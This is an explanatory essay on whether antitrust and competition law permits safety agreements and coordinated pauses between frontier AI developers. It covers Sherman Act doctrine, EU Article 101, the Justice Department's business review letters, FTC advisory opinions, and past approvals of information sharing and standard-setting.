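# Antitrust pre-clearance as a route to safety agreements between AI developers

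## Why safety agreements between rival AI developers raise antitrust questions

Antitrust law, called competition law outside the United States, prohibits agreements and conduct that harm competition. Its most familiar target is a deal between rivals to charge the same price, divide up customers or produce less instead of competing. Rivals also cooperate for better reasons, and competition authorities sometimes tell companies in advance whether they would challenge a planned agreement. An assurance is any statement by a competition authority, in a letter or in guidance, that it does not expect to act against a described agreement.

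It is unclear whether an assurance could cover safety agreements between frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. A developer might make a safety commitment, a promise about testing, information sharing, safeguards or release conditions. It might go further and join a coordinated pause, in which rivals agree to stop or slow the development or release of models under stated conditions.

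AI developers have a reason to slow down jointly, because one that slows down alone loses ground. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, says that one company could pause at once, but that this would mostly change who the front-runner is, and whoever carried on while others stopped could inherit the lead. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company that makes money from frontier models has an interest in concluding that it should not stop by itself, so its word is not neutral evidence, but outside evidence points the same way. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on catastrophic risks from technology, called on all AI developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. The legal scholar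 Felstead, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), attributed this to mistrust, since no developer could be confident that the others would follow. Some may also not have thought a pause was needed.

### When parallel decisions become an agreement

In the United States the main provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes illegal every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Each of these requires at least two parties, so a developer that decides by itself to hold back a model does not breach Section 1, however much it cuts its own output. The same is true if five developers each decide separately to hold back, even if each has watched the others do it. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone subscribers sued regional phone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint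 because parallel behaviour, without facts that suggest an agreement, is not enough to support a Section 1 claim.

Courts can infer an agreement between rivals from their conduct, even if nothing is written down. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator asked eight film distributors to impose minimum ticket prices, in a letter that named all eight as recipients. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court held that knowing of the common plan and taking part in it was enough to establish an unlawful agreement. An open invitation to rivals therefore carries some risk when matching conduct follows, even if nobody signs anything. According to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), subscribers to AI services made roughly this argument in September 2026, when they sued Anthropic and three rivals whose leaders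 had publicly welcomed its chief executive's call for a slowdown and a narrow antitrust waiver.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025), an earlier and longer paper, applies the distinction to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities and stops work on any model that fails. The other developers are told of the failure and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet certain safety thresholds. Felstead sees little antitrust concern if each developer pauses voluntarily, under no more than public pressure, but considerable risk if they sign a contract to pause. Alternatively, each developer could sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who would run the tests and tell everyone when to stop. Felstead finds this version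 easier to defend, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. Still, one company's failed test would suppress another company's output, and after *Interstate Circuit*, making the promises through a middleman seems unlikely to hide the agreement. If a law requires the pause, the antitrust problem goes away, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring.

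OpenAI's charter shows how easily a unilateral commitment can lead to an agreement between rivals. The company promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting the project would presumably require that project's consent, and the charter refers to working out the specifics in case-by-case agreements. Felstead concludes that carrying out the promise might produce an unlawful agreement to restrict output, though much would depend on the details.

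A pause holds only if each developer has committed to it, knows what triggers it and can check that the others have stopped. A plaintiff would use those same terms to prove in court that an agreement existed.

### The per se rule and the rule of reason

A Section 1 case requires proof that an agreement exists and that it restrains trade unreasonably. Every contract restrains trade a little by binding its parties, so courts cannot apply the statute literally and instead read it as a ban on unreasonable restraints. They have two main ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

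Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements without hearing any justification. The rule usually covers price fixing, market division and output restrictions between competitors, because these are so likely to harm competition that judges see no point in studying the industry each time. Under the rule of reason, which governs most cases, a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition, which requires evidence about the business, the history of the restraint and the reasons for it. Courts sometimes take a "quick look" instead, when anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see the harm.

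A coordinated pause closely resembles an output restriction, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. Per se condemnation is likely enough to worry a company's lawyers, but not certain. *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) concerned a college sports association's limits on televised football games. The Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits between competitors per se, but it applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot offer its product without some common rules. The association still lost. That reasoning fits frontier AI developers badly, since they can build and sell models without agreeing to stop. Felstead notes that courts may also hold back from the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, and developers could try that argument for a pause.

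### The engineers' safety defence

If a court did apply the rule of reason, the developers might try to defend their agreement by showing that it made the world safer. The leading case on whether they could is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978; full text on Justia).

The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers who worked on projects such as bridges, office buildings, airports and factories. Section 11(c) of its code of ethics, dating from July 1964, banned competitive bidding. Members could not give a client any price information that would let the client compare engineers on cost before choosing one. The client was supposed to choose an engineer based on background and reputation, and only then discuss the fee. If the client insisted on bids, the engineer had to withdraw.

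The federal government sued in 1972. The society admitted the essential facts but argued that the ban protected public safety. It said that pressure to quote the lowest price would tempt engineers to do inferior work, and that clients who hired the lowest bidder would endanger the public. The trial court never decided whether this was true. It found the ban unlawful on its face, and the Supreme Court took the case to decide whether the judge should have examined the evidence first.

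The Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected safety. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court, was willing to assume that bidding leads to some bad engineering. A client might sensibly care more about quality than price, and a single engineer who refused to quote a price until he understood the job would break no law. The society broke the law by imposing that choice on every client. Its defence weakened its case, because the ban could protect quality only if it kept prices up. Stevens read the Sherman Act as Congress's judgment that competition improves every element of a bargain, including safety, so a court applying the rule of reason may ask only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. He called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". An industry that thinks competition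 does not suit it has to ask Congress for an exemption, like those Congress had already given to farm cooperatives and insurers.

Because the Court was describing the rule of reason, its holding would apply to a frontier developer even if the per se rule did not. The developer would still have to show that its pause was good for competition, even if it had shown that the pause was good for humanity.

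Felstead suggests that courts might treat AI more leniently because its harms could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. Stevens's opinion weakens that argument. A collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, and Stevens listed cars, drugs and aircraft components among the things that can seriously harm the public. He concluded that an exception for potentially dangerous goods would amount to repealing the statute.

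The decision leaves a few small openings for safety agreements. In a footnote, Stevens observed that courts had upheld marketing restraints related to product safety, provided that they had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public. The society also remained free to ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Justice Harry Blackmun, in a concurrence that Justice William Rehnquist joined, thought the ban far too broad to survive but declined to say that courts could never count benefits other than competition when a profession regulates itself. These passages might help defend a closely tailored safety commitment, but they seem less likely to save an agreement to stop work altogether.

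### Article 101 in the European Union

European law formally allows for justifications, but Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union first prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. The prohibition also covers decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices", in which rivals stop short of an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The treaty's examples include agreements that limit or control "production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a coordinated pause would be hard to describe in other terms.

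Some agreements are so harmful by nature that an authority does not have to prove their effects. Lawyers call these restrictions by object, and price fixing is the standard example. The category resembles the American per se rule, except that companies can still get an exemption under Article 101(3) by showing that their agreement meets four conditions.

- It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
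- It gives consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
- It contains only restrictions that are indispensable to achieving that benefit.
- It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

An agreement must meet every condition, and the last is particularly difficult for a pause. A pause that leaves out a serious competitor may let that competitor take the lead, which would defeat its purpose. But if every serious competitor joins, very little competition over new models may remain while the pause lasts.

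### Who can sue in the United States

Two federal agencies enforce Section 1, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Both can bring civil cases, in which they mostly seek orders to end the conduct. Only the Antitrust Division can bring criminal cases, which may end in fines for companies and prison for individuals.

State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, and under their own states' antitrust statutes. Federal enforcement policy does not bind them. Customers and rivals can also sue, and can recover three times their losses. Private plaintiffs bring most American antitrust suits, and customers can combine their claims in a class action. For a company with many millions of subscribers, a small overcharge on each subscription adds up to a large sum when tripled.

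### Four steps of growing restraint

A developer's antitrust risk depends on what it agrees to do. Possible agreements range from those that leave the parties almost entirely free to compete to those that suspend competition between them.

Sharing risk information is the mildest form of safety agreement. One developer tells the others about a safety incident, a near miss or a method that made its model safer, and each still decides for itself what to build and when to sell it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing arrangement among its members in March 2025. The antitrust worry is that a description of an unreleased model's weaknesses may also reveal to a rival what the model can do and when it will be released. An article in ProMarket argued that even an alliance of AI companies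 formed to share security information and best practices risks breaching Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

Common tests require a little more cooperation. Developers agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities, or they test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when each ran its own evaluations on the other's public models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may explain why the two companies tested only models already on the market. That is a guess, and commercial secrecy would explain it just as well. A common test does not in itself limit what anyone sells, although a very expensive one could shut out smaller competitors if customers insisted on it.

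When developers agree on shared conditions for release, they start to limit what they sell. They might promise not to release any model that fails a given test, or to give only trusted partners access in the first months. They might also agree to give the US government longer to examine new models than the 30 days requested in a recent executive order. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) discusses both staged access and longer government review, and warns that coordinating on staged access could resemble an output restraint. The resemblance is real, although the paper's authors have a reason to stress the danger because they contributed to a bill that would protect such coordination.

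A coordinated pause is the most restrictive step. The developers stop or slow down together, and customers get products later than they would under competition.

Common tests, release conditions and pauses can overlap. A common test becomes a release condition once the parties promise to act on the result, and a release condition that no foreseeable model can meet is effectively a pause.

### Why developers want an assurance

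A developer that cannot tell how a court would treat its plan may drop it, and several accounts suggest that this happens. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, told Congress that because of antitrust concerns, the forum's members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation by Chinese companies and had not discussed how to counter it. In distillation, one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. Anthropic had asked US regulators in 2024 for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows. That December, the two federal antitrust agencies instead withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They have since opened a public inquiry into new ones.

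Most of this testimony comes from companies that would like legal protection or from people who want to give it to them. Antitrust is also a convenient reason for not helping a rival, and the *Just Security* article concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may play a part. But the fear does not have to be legally well founded to deter cooperation. As Felstead points out, even when a company would probably win, its general counsel has to ask whether it wants years of litigation, with triple damages if it loses.

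With an assurance from the antitrust authority, a company's lawyers would no longer have to guess the authority's view of a plan. If the plan is probably lawful, that may be all a cautious company needs before it lets its researchers talk to a competitor's. However, a statement from a federal agency does not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

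## How business review letters and advisory opinions work

In the United States, a company can ask either federal antitrust agency whether it expects to act against conduct the company proposes. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division replies with a business review letter, which states its present enforcement intention. The Federal Trade Commission replies with an advisory opinion, which usually comes from its staff but may come from the commissioners. Neither agency normally rules on whether the conduct would be legal.

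### Asking the Justice Department

The Justice Department's *28 CFR § 50.6 Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure* sets out the Division's procedure in eleven short paragraphs. According to its preamble, the department has no authority to give advisory opinions to private parties. It can only state its own enforcement plans, which helps explain the guarded wording of its letters.

Anyone planning business conduct can write to the Assistant Attorney General who heads the Division. The reply covers only the parties that joined the request. In April 2020, for example, five medical suppliers got a letter for their joint work on protective equipment and medicines. According to White & Case's *For COVID-19 Competitor Collaborations* (2020), another supplier that wanted to join them filed its own request and got its own letter. If four frontier developers got a letter and a fifth signed their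 agreement later, the fifth would also have to file its own request.

Only proposed conduct qualifies for review. In its introduction to the procedure, the Justice Department says the most common reason it refuses to consider a request is that the conduct has already begun. The regulation does not explain this limit. Once rivals have started to act together, the Division would presumably rather investigate a possible violation than give advice.

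The companies must make a "full and true disclosure", which includes all relevant data, complete copies of the documents that would put the plan into effect, and a detailed account of any oral side agreements. The Division can ask for more information and also makes its own inquiries. AI developers cannot supply the documents until they have negotiated at least a draft, so they have to do much of their talking before anyone has assured them that the talks are legally safe.

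Many of the requests that the Division receives concern joint ventures or exchanges of information between companies. In *What Is A Business Review?*, the Justice Department lists what it would like to see in such cases. For an information exchange, the list includes:

- a sample of all the information that the companies would exchange, and the method they would use
- the competitors that would be left out, with their market shares or capacity
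- the ten largest customers for the products involved
- any safeguards against revealing one company's details to its competitors
- all documents that discuss whether the exchange is legal or how it would affect prices

A group of developers that wanted to share reports of safety incidents would therefore have to show the government what such a report looks like, which seems manageable. Listing the competitors left out of the group might be more uncomfortable, because the government could ask why they were left out.

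The Division usually gives one of three answers: that it does not presently intend to bring an enforcement action, that it declines to state its intentions, or that it will sue if the companies go ahead. If it declines, the companies know little more than they did before they asked, and their plan is now public. Under the regulation, companies cannot rely on oral clearance, only on a written letter signed by the Assistant Attorney General or a delegate.

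Companies can withdraw a request at any time, but the Division reserves the right to keep what they submitted and use it "for all governmental purposes", which seems to include investigating the same companies. If the Division never replies to a request, it remains free to act later.

When the Division replies, it places the request and its answer in a public file and issues a press release. The supporting information follows within 30 days and stays open to the public for a year. A company can ask the department to withhold particular documents, but it must say for how long and show good cause, such as harm to its position with customers or competitors. The department makes the final decision. The regulation also allows limits on disclosure in the national interest, which could matter to a developer whose evidence includes ways to misuse its model.

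### What a "present" intention is worth

Under paragraph 9 of the regulation, a letter states the Division's enforcement intention only "as of the date of the letter". The Division "remains completely free" to bring any case that it later believes the public interest requires. The text does not require it to show that the facts have changed, warn the company first or overlook what the company did in the meantime. A federal court in Rhode Island had taken a similar view before the regulation existed. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1962), which the Justice Department cites in its introduction, the court held that a statement of "present intention not to take action" does not give future immunity.

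A favourable letter offers the most comfort against criminal prosecution. According to the same paragraph, the Division has never brought a criminal case after stating that it did not intend to act, provided the companies made full and true disclosure when they asked. This past practice is not a promise, and the Division still refers to prosecution as its "right". But the practice has a sound basis because, as White & Case points out, criminal antitrust cases depend on the defendant's state of mind. It would be hard to prove a guilty state of mind in a company that described its plan truthfully to the prosecutors, received no objection and then did what it had described. The firm calls the result "de facto immunity" from criminal prosecution, which may be reason enough for an executive worried about prison to request a letter. It advises companies on such requests and so has some reason to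 talk them up, but its reasoning here seems right.

The Division makes no similar statement about civil suits. A letter also does not bind a court hearing a case brought by someone else, although it can help the defence. In a 2004 patent case that White & Case cite, a federal court in Delaware was "strongly persuaded" by a letter about the arrangement in dispute.

### From railroad releases to seven-day reviews

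According to the preamble, the practice began before the regulation with a "railroad release", in which the Division agreed not to start criminal proceedings. The Division then extended it to "merger clearance", in which it stated its present intention toward a planned merger or acquisition. It issued the formal regulation on February 1, 1968, and amended it in 1973 and 1977. The letters still give their strongest assurance against criminal prosecution, which was all the railroad release covered.

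Delay has been a chronic weakness of business review letters. The Division usually replied within three to six months, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026), and some companies waited much longer. Bloomberg Law's *Flurry of DOJ Business Review Letters Breaks Trend* (2020) reports that ordinary requests answered since 2015 took 79 to 346 days. White & Case calculated an average of about 190 days for 2014 to 2018. Companies have to wait for a reply before they proceed, so they can lose the project if the reply is slow.

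The department acknowledged in *What Is A Business Review?* that a slow process would be worth less and that fewer companies would use it. As a pilot, it offered to try its best to answer companies planning a joint venture or an information exchange within 60 to 90 days if they sent the listed material with their request. It called these periods "targets, not deadlines", and the later figures suggest that it often missed them. It also promised replies within 30 business days on export trade, and by 2020 a Justice Department web page listed a separate expedited procedure for hurricanes.

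On March 24, 2020, the Justice Department and the FTC announced a much faster procedure for joint efforts against COVID-19. *Competitor Collaborations During COVID-19* (Lent and Keskey, 2020) reports that the Antitrust Division aimed to settle requests about public health and safety within seven calendar days of receiving all the information it needed. Companies could apply by email. The Division answered the first two requests in five and six days, even though the suppliers that applied had already started some of the work, which would normally have disqualified them.

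The agencies needed only a joint statement to do this, so the usual wait depends largely on priorities and staff. An administration that considered AI safety urgent could presumably do the same for frontier developers. However, the medical suppliers had an unusually easy case, because they were helping federal agencies, at those agencies' request, to get more supplies to people who needed them. The antitrust agencies would have to think harder about a safety agreement that delayed a product.

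### Asking the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's procedure is in 16 CFR 1.1 to 1.4, and its filing rule dates from 1979, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. The FTC's *Guidance From Staff of the Bureau of Competition’s Health Care Division* gives the clearest account of how the procedure works in practice. It reflects the experience of the staff who handle most of the competition requests, but the commissioners have not approved it.

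Any person, partnership or corporation under the FTC's jurisdiction can ask the FTC for an advisory opinion, and there is no fee. Some nonprofits fall outside that jurisdiction, and the FTC has passed requests involving them to the Justice Department, so an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum would need to check whether it is covered before filing. The two agencies agree between themselves which one will handle each request, so companies cannot freely choose.

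Like the Justice Department, the FTC staff reviews only future conduct. It will not answer hypothetical questions, so the companies must have a detailed plan and intend to carry it out. If a request describes conduct that has already begun and raises competition concerns, the staff may open an investigation instead of writing an opinion. Companies may still prepare before they ask. Doctors planning a joint network, for instance, may work out its structure and discuss it with insurers, as long as they do not yet agree on prices or other important terms. By analogy, developers could probably design an incident-sharing system together before they file, but they should not start acting on one another's test results.

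The staff want to know why the companies are planning the activity, why they have structured it that way and why a less restrictive version would not work. The staff do not routinely check the answers and cannot compel outsiders to provide information. They normally turn down requests that would require an extensive investigation. The FTC also ordinarily refuses if it is already investigating substantially the same conduct, or if that conduct is or has been at issue in a current government proceeding.

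This makes the procedure a poor fit for some of the questions that AI developers would raise. According to the guidance, it works best when the market facts are fairly clear and the answer is unlikely to depend on market power. Frontier AI changes quickly and has a handful of leading companies, so market power would be hard to leave out. But the staff note that when they cannot do a full rule-of-reason analysis, they may still be able to say whether a plan would be illegal per se. Even that limited answer could be very useful to a developer's lawyers, because it would give them the FTC staff's view of whether a court was likely to hear their justification at all.

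### Commission opinions and staff opinions

The commissioners consider a request themselves if it raises a substantial or novel question without clear precedent, or if the subject is of significant public interest. An agreement between frontier developers about dangerous models would seem to qualify on both grounds. But the commissioners respond only "where practicable", and the staff write most opinions even when a company has asked for one from the Commission. When the guidance came out, the FTC had issued more than 100 opinions on health care since 1982, and only nine of them came from the Commission.

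The difference matters most if the FTC changes its mind. The Commission can rescind its own opinion when the public interest requires it, but it must notify the company. It will not then act against the company for anything it did in good-faith reliance on the opinion, as long as the company disclosed all the relevant facts accurately and stops when notified. If the Commission approved an exchange of safety information and withdrew its approval two years later, the developers would have to end the exchange, but the FTC would not pursue them for those two years.

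A staff opinion lacks this protection. It typically states whether the staff would recommend that the Commission take action, and the commissioners have not formally approved it. The commissioners can rescind the advice and, where appropriate, bring a case. The Justice Department's regulation has no equivalent of the reliance rule either. A Commission opinion therefore protects a developer against a change of policy better than a staff opinion or a business review letter does, but it is the hardest of the three to get.

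An FTC advisory opinion does not bind the Justice Department, so a company that holds one could still face criminal charges.

The Justice Department lets a company withdraw a request at any time, but the FTC staff may refuse, particularly if they have already spent a lot of time on the request or think other companies would learn from the answer. They generally refuse when the company's only reason is that it expects an unfavorable answer.

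| | Business review letter | FTC advisory opinion |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The Assistant Attorney General who heads the Antitrust Division, or a delegate | The Commission, or more often its staff |
| **Time taken** | Usually three to six months; about a week for the first pandemic requests | Occasionally a few weeks, typically at least several months |
| **Publicity** | Request and reply become public together, and supporting information follows within 30 days; companies can ask to keep parts confidential | Request and opinion become public once the company has received the advice; companies can ask to keep parts confidential |
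| **Effect on the agency** | The Division can still sue; it reports no criminal case after full disclosure | The Commission can rescind, but protects good-faith reliance on its own opinions; staff opinions do not bind it |
| **Effect on others** | Does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, though a court may find it persuasive | Does not bind courts, other government bodies or private plaintiffs, though it may be persuasive |

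### How often companies have asked

Between 1991 and 2021 the Justice Department issued more than 150 business review letters, according to Morrison Foerster. Bloomberg Law found that the department often issued 20 or more a year in the 1990s, but only four in total from 2015 through 2019. The pandemic pushed the annual number up to nine in 2020.

Most of the published letters are approvals, but the Antitrust Division granted fewer than half of the requests it closed in fiscal years 2005 to 2019. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics, FY 2005–2014* and *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics, FY 2010–2019* together show 66 closed requests for that period. The Division granted 31, declined to state its intentions in eight, and denied none. Companies withdrew the other 27, about two in five.

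Some of those companies may have changed their plans or grown tired of waiting. But according to Bloomberg Law, a company can also withdraw its request once officials hint that the answer will be unfavourable. No refusal is then published, and other companies don't learn where the limit was. Roughly half of the companies that asked got a yes, and these were companies that thought their chances were good enough to apply. An AI developer that looked only at the published letters would think the Division approves nearly every request.

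The FTC's record is harder to compare. An FTC index listed 384 advisory opinions, but these cover consumer protection as well as competition, including advice on labelling light bulbs and marking collectibles with the word "copy". The competition opinions mostly concern health care, and neither agency developed its practices in an industry much like frontier AI.

### Inactive since 2021, reopened in July 2026

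Use of the business review programme nearly stopped after the Biden administration took office in 2021, although the regulation remained in place. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics, FY 2015–2024* show two requests and no letters granted in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. Frontier developers began to make safety commitments in those same years, when they might first have had a use for the programme.

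On July 8, 2026, Dina Kallay, a Deputy Assistant Attorney General in the Antitrust Division, announced at Hudson Institute's *America's Competitive Edge* (2026), an event about antitrust, technology standards and intellectual property, that the Division would start issuing business review letters again. She gave companies an "open invitation" to request them. The two agencies had already opened their inquiry into new collaboration guidelines on February 23, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

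An invitation does not guarantee a prompt or useful answer. Morrison Foerster warns that the Division is short of staff and that replies may take longer than the three to six months they used to take. The Division's head normally signs the letters, and its leadership has been unsettled, so a developer might request a letter under one official and receive the answer from another. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took over direct oversight of the Division in June 2026 without a formal announcement. Democratic senators then questioned President Trump's nominee to lead the Division, Adam Candeub, about his independence, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence*.

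On August 5, four weeks after the restart, the Justice Department withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 to a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, quoting paragraph 9 of the regulation. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued to Institutional Shareholder Services* (2026) concluded that a letter gives "only limited and time-bound security" and advised other companies to check that their business still matches what they described to the department.

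No new business review letter, in AI or any other field, appears to have become public between the restart and early December 2026. This is only weak evidence of a lack of interest. An AI developer could have applied in July and still be waiting for an answer, since about five months is within the normal waiting time, and the Division does not publish a request until it has acted on it.

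## What the US agencies have approved and refused

The Justice Department's published letters cover several proposals similar to AI safety agreements. Energy companies wanted to warn one another about security flaws, tobacco companies wanted to agree on how to test their products, and drug makers wanted to jointly promise restraint for the public good. The department did not object to the warnings or the tests, but said it would sue over the drug makers' promise.

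### Sharing warnings

In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that works on the energy industry's technical problems, wanted energy companies to exchange information about threats to their computer systems. A presidential commission had already concluded in 1997 that cooperation within industries was the quickest and most efficient protection, and a 1998 directive had required the Department of Energy to coordinate the work. EPRI asked for a business review letter, and the Department of Justice (2000) sent it a favourable one that October.

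Participants would share good practice, such as how to look for weaknesses and restore service after an attack. They would also report flaws in particular products, along with test results, proposed fixes and any doubts about those fixes. Manufacturers could join to deal with flaws in their own equipment. EPRI thought the exchange might eventually lead to common security specifications and carry real-time warnings of attacks.

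In return, EPRI offered to limit exchanges to physical or computer security and to bar anyone from discussing equipment prices or revealing a company's own prices, capacity or future plans. EPRI would not recommend for or against any product, and each company would decide for itself what to buy and how much security risk to accept. Any company directly involved in producing or delivering energy could join on equal terms.

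The department explained in a single paragraph that it saw no threat to competition with those limits in place and that cheaper security could benefit consumers. It reserved the right to act if the exchange turned out to be anticompetitive in purpose or effect.

EPRI's scheme is an inexact precedent for incident-sharing between AI developers, although the two could look much alike. The energy companies were mostly reporting flaws in equipment they had bought, whereas a frontier developer would be reporting flaws in the product it sells. The department also relied on EPRI's ban on discussing "future product innovation", and a developer that warned others about an unreleased model might well break such a ban.

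In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC turned the EPRI letter into general guidance, the *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. Some companies had hesitated to share threat information because their advisers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies replied that antitrust should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing, and that they would apply the rule of reason, looking at why companies were sharing, what they shared and whether it was likely to harm competition. A threat signature, for example, is a string of data that identifies a particular piece of malware, which helps the recipient block an attack without revealing the sender's prices or business plans.

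The agencies gave this broad assurance with little experience. They noted that the Division had reviewed only one cybersecurity exchange, EPRI's, and they took much of their general analysis from the collaboration guidelines they later withdrew. They also warned that companies could not use an exchange as cover for fixing prices or dividing markets. The Division had given a similar warning in 1998, when it approved exchanges about repairing the Year 2000 computer problem.

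A second cybersecurity case came later in 2014. CyberPoint, a security company, planned a platform called TruSTAR on which members could report attempted attacks anonymously, suggest remedies and ask one another follow-up questions. According to the Justice Department's *Digest of Business Reviews, 2008-2015*, the Division thought harm was unlikely because the platform's purpose was legitimate, the data were highly technical, and members could not share competitively sensitive information.

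Companies have also won approval to warn one another about people. In 1994 the Division cleared a database of fraud and other serious misconduct in the mortgage industry. According to the Justice Department's *Digest Of Business Reviews, 1994*, an outside vendor would pass on the reports without identifying the companies that supplied them, and each subscriber would decide for itself how to treat anyone reported. In 2013 the FTC staff approved an information exchange among money transmitters, advising that it was unlikely to harm competition and might help protect consumers. Frontier developers could cite these approvals to support sharing reports about customers who misuse their models, provided each developer decides separately whom to ban.

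The Division has treated safety as a possible benefit to competition. In 2012 it approved STARS Alliance, in which seven electricity companies with nuclear plants planned to share staff, equipment and best practices, and to coordinate some planning and operations. The Justice Department said the alliance might help competition by "lowering costs, increasing output, or improving safety". This is consistent with the Supreme Court's decision about the engineers, who wanted safety to excuse a restriction on competition, because the nuclear operators hardly restricted competition. They mostly sold power in different places, and where they competed, they did not set the market price. No member had to take part in any activity. Frontier developers compete much more directly, so they could not expect such an easy review if they coordinated their operations.

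### Common tests and voluntary standards

In January 1993 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division cleared a joint venture by smokeless tobacco companies to develop uniform methods for measuring nicotine and moisture. The *Digest Of Business Reviews, 1993* gives no reasons, but the facts were favourable. The companies were responding to a 1986 law on smokeless tobacco and health, and the Department of Health and Human Services had asked them for common methods. Any manufacturer, packager or importer could join. Common tests for a model's dangerous capabilities would be similar, as long as the developers agreed only on how to measure and each company decided for itself how to respond to the results.

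The Media Rating Council, which audits the audience figures used to price advertising, went slightly further in 2008. It wanted any rating service replacing an accredited product to get the new version accredited before dropping the old one. The Justice Department accepted the rule, noting that compliance was voluntary and that the rule did not affect entirely new products. This very mild rule is about the closest thing in the digests to a shared condition for release.

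In 1990, Congress gave the television industry a three-year antitrust exemption so that it could write voluntary guidelines on violence in its programmes. When the exemption expired, an association of independent stations asked the Justice Department whether it could continue and expand the work. The Department compared this to ordinary standard-setting and had no objection. It apparently thought the stations could continue without an exemption.

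An assurance can also cover the talks that precede an agreement. In 1996 clothing and footwear companies wanted to meet labour, consumer and human rights groups to discuss standards for decent working conditions. They had not yet written any standards and asked only about the discussions. The Justice Department's *Digest Of Business Reviews, 1996* lists the precautions: participants would not seek or disclose sensitive information, lawyers would attend every meeting, and the group would keep written agendas and minutes. The Division added the condition that direct competitors should not sit together in small working groups, where conversations tend to be more detailed. A similar letter could help AI developers who are nervous about negotiating even a draft.

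When a group sets a standard, the Division reviews how the group made its choice, not whether it chose the best technology. In 2002 a committee of the American Welding Society based a standard for welding robots on one member's proprietary product, although other members preferred a more widely used alternative. The Justice Department's *Digest Of Business Reviews, 2002-2007* records that the Division did not object, because the procedure was open, the committee had considered both options carefully and the owner had waived its rights for anyone who followed the standard. AI developers would be wise to follow the same procedure if they adopted a test that one of them had invented.

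VITA is a trade association that sets standards for a type of computer architecture. Standards often rely on patented inventions, and once manufacturers have built products around a standard, a patent's owner can demand much more than they expected to pay. VITA said this had happened to its members. In 2006 it proposed that participants disclose any essential patents in advance, promise to license them on fair terms and declare the highest royalty they would charge. The groups writing the standards could consider the declared royalties when choosing between technologies, but were not allowed to discuss or negotiate them.

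The Division applied the rule of reason because it saw no sign that the policy was disguised price fixing. It found that the policy would preserve competition between patent owners and help the groups make better-informed choices. The ban on joint discussion would keep buyers from combining to force royalties down. The following year the Division cleared a similar but optional policy at IEEE, an engineers' association. By analogy, frontier developers could each use a common format to publish their own conditions for releasing a model, without negotiating them with each other.

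### Keeping rivals' secrets apart

A patent pool licenses several companies' patents under a common scheme, so that a manufacturer does not have to bargain with every owner. It can also let rivals set prices together or learn about one another's business. In 2002 the owners of patents on third-generation mobile phone technology proposed a looser version for five competing radio standards. The Division was worried that this might reduce competition between the standards, so the owners agreed to set up a separate company for each one to decide royalties and handle other sensitive matters independently.

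In 2008, seven companies with patents on radio tags proposed a different safeguard for their patent pool. An independent administrator would run the pool day to day and give members only aggregated information. The pool would also accept only complementary patents, so that members would not jointly set prices for technologies that could compete. The Justice Department approved the pool, counting these arrangements among its "numerous safeguards".

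Makers of chainsaws and other small powered equipment had a problem closer to that of AI developers, because they needed to discuss technology not yet on the market. In 1994 they were helping the Environmental Protection Agency negotiate emissions standards, which required confidential information about new engines and the cost of making them cleaner. Their trade association offered to collect this information from each company and give its members and the agency only combined figures. The Justice Department thought these steps significantly reduced the antitrust risk.

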